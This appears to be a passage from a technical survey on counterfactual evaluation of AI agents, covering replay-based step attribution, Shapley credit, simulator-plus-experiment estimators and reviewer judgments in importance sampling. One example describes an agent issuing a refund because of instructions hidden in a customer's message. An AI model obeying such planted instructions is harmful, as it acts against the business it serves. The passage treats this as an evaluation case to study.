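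When an agent's behavior varies between runs, comparing a single run with the intervention to a single run without it can be misleading. If an intervention does nothing and each copy independently succeeds half the time, a quarter of the pairs will look like rescues and a quarter like ruined sessions. *RippleCP* repeats unstable comparisons and doesn't discard any pair because of its sign. Repetition gives the intervention's average effect from a given state, but it can't show that the intervention rescued a particular run.

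Randomness also makes it hard to say which step caused a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) redraws the agent's decision at one step, reruns the rest of the session several times and measures how often the bad outcome still occurs. Redrawing an early, irrelevant decision can appear to help, because the agent also makes all its later decisions afresh. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still clearly changes the outcome. If an agent pays a refund because of instructions hidden in a customer's message, that step should be the decision to pay rather than the payment itself.

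Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so testing them separately gives each full credit. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every possible set of the other steps. In an artificial three-step test where the first two steps jointly caused the failure, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and the third about 0, which adds up to nearly the correct total of 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial models with known answers and excluded real tools with side effects.

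### A simulator and a small experiment

A sandbox can produce new endings to a session, but the company may not know how real customers would have rated them. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that a small randomised experiment can supply the ratings. They study how to choose between language models when users have picked the models themselves. A user who likes short answers may pick a terse model and also rate it highly, so the logged ratings are confounded.

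Let x be the request, a the model, m its output and Y the user's rating. The experiment assigns models at random, which gives r(x, m), the average rating of output m for request x. The simulator reruns each model on stored requests. The value of model a is then

V(a) = average over requests x of the average of r(x, m) over the outputs m that model a produces for x.

Suppose two models answer similar complaints. In the experiment, replies that ask for a photograph satisfy 70% of customers and other replies satisfy 50%. In simulation, the first model asks for a photograph 80% of the time and the second 30%. Their estimated satisfaction rates are 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% and 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56%.

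The calculation doesn't use the confounded log. Directly comparing the two models' results in the experiment would also work, since both were assigned at random. But the simulator makes better use of a small experiment, because every rated reply helps to evaluate both models, whichever one wrote it.

The theorem needs several conditions:

- The simulator must reproduce what the models would really write, and the experiment must cover the same kinds of output.
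- Users must rate a given output in the same way in the experiment and in ordinary use.
- The choice of model must affect the rating only through the output.
- The experiment must cover the same mix of requests as the population of interest.
- Once the request and the model are fixed, nothing hidden about the user may affect the output.

The log can still reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using it on stored outputs from real models, and measured how far each method's recommended model fell short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. For news summaries, with 2,000 log entries and 20 randomised ratings, the average shortfall was 0.0170 using the randomised ratings alone and 0.0128 using the best method that drew on the log. With 200 randomised ratings, using them alone was slightly better (0.0121 against 0.0128).

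In a coding test, using the log only to learn useful features of a patch worked well when the score favoured small, focused patches. When the weight on fixing the bug rose above about 0.25, methods that used the logged outcomes did better. In both tests, the researchers created the logs and experiments by resampling stored outputs, so the results compare the estimators but do not test the theorem directly.

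The last condition in the list restricts the theorem to a single request and a single output, and agent sessions usually violate it. When the refund agent asked for a photograph, the customer never replied, perhaps because she had posted an empty box. If so, the hidden fact affected the transcript as well as whether a refund was a good outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis leave such interactions to future work. For now, the theorem could help a shop evaluate an agent's single reply to a stored message, but not a whole session with reviewers and customers. Randomised interventions like those of Sawarni and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't require a simulator.

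### Asking people how the session would have ended

A company without a sandbox can ask people to judge what would have happened without the intervention. In the hidden-warning example, reviewers intervened at 500 steps, and the result for those steps depends on who answers.

| Who judges | Judged success without intervention | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate judge who knows about the warnings | 32% | +26 |
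| A judge who relies on how similar sessions in the log ended | 68% | −10 |
| Reviewers who know about the warnings but exaggerate the danger by 15 points | 17% | +41 |

An outside expert who reads only the log can therefore reproduce its confounding exactly. Reviewers have the missing information, but they have an interest in believing their interventions were necessary. The company could ask reviewers for a prediction when they make the decision, before anyone knows the result, or give the warning to a second person who had no part in the session. It could also compare reviewers' predictions for sessions they left alone with what happened, which would reveal some kinds of exaggeration.

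Adding these judgments to the log as extra sessions creates another bias. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) gives an example with two equally common situations. The reward is always 1 in the first and 0 in the second, whatever action is taken, so every policy is worth 0.5. Suppose an expert correctly judges the reward of the untried action, but only in the first situation. If the analyst adds that judgment as a new case, the first situation makes up two of the three cases, and the estimate rises to 2/3 even though every reward in the data is correct.

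Tang and Wiens avoid this by splitting each real case's weight between its actual outcome and the judged one. Suppose the shop in the hidden-warning example obtains accurate judgments for all 500 intervened steps. The estimated value of never intervening is then 0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 32% = 50%, which is correct. If the judgments are 10 points too low, the estimate falls to 45%.

People's judgments are rarely free of such errors. Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, studied where to use such judgments in a doubly robust estimator for a single decision. If the analyst uses biased judgments only to train the outcome predictions, the real outcomes correct the bias on average, but the bias remains if she also uses the judgments in the weighted correction. In their simulations, using the judgments only for training worked better when both the judgments and the prediction model were flawed.

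That protection requires the right propensities. An analyst has these when a company randomises interventions, but not when reviewers act on unlogged calls. It also requires positivity. If reviewers stopped every refund of a certain kind, there are no real payments of that kind to use in correcting errors in the judgments.
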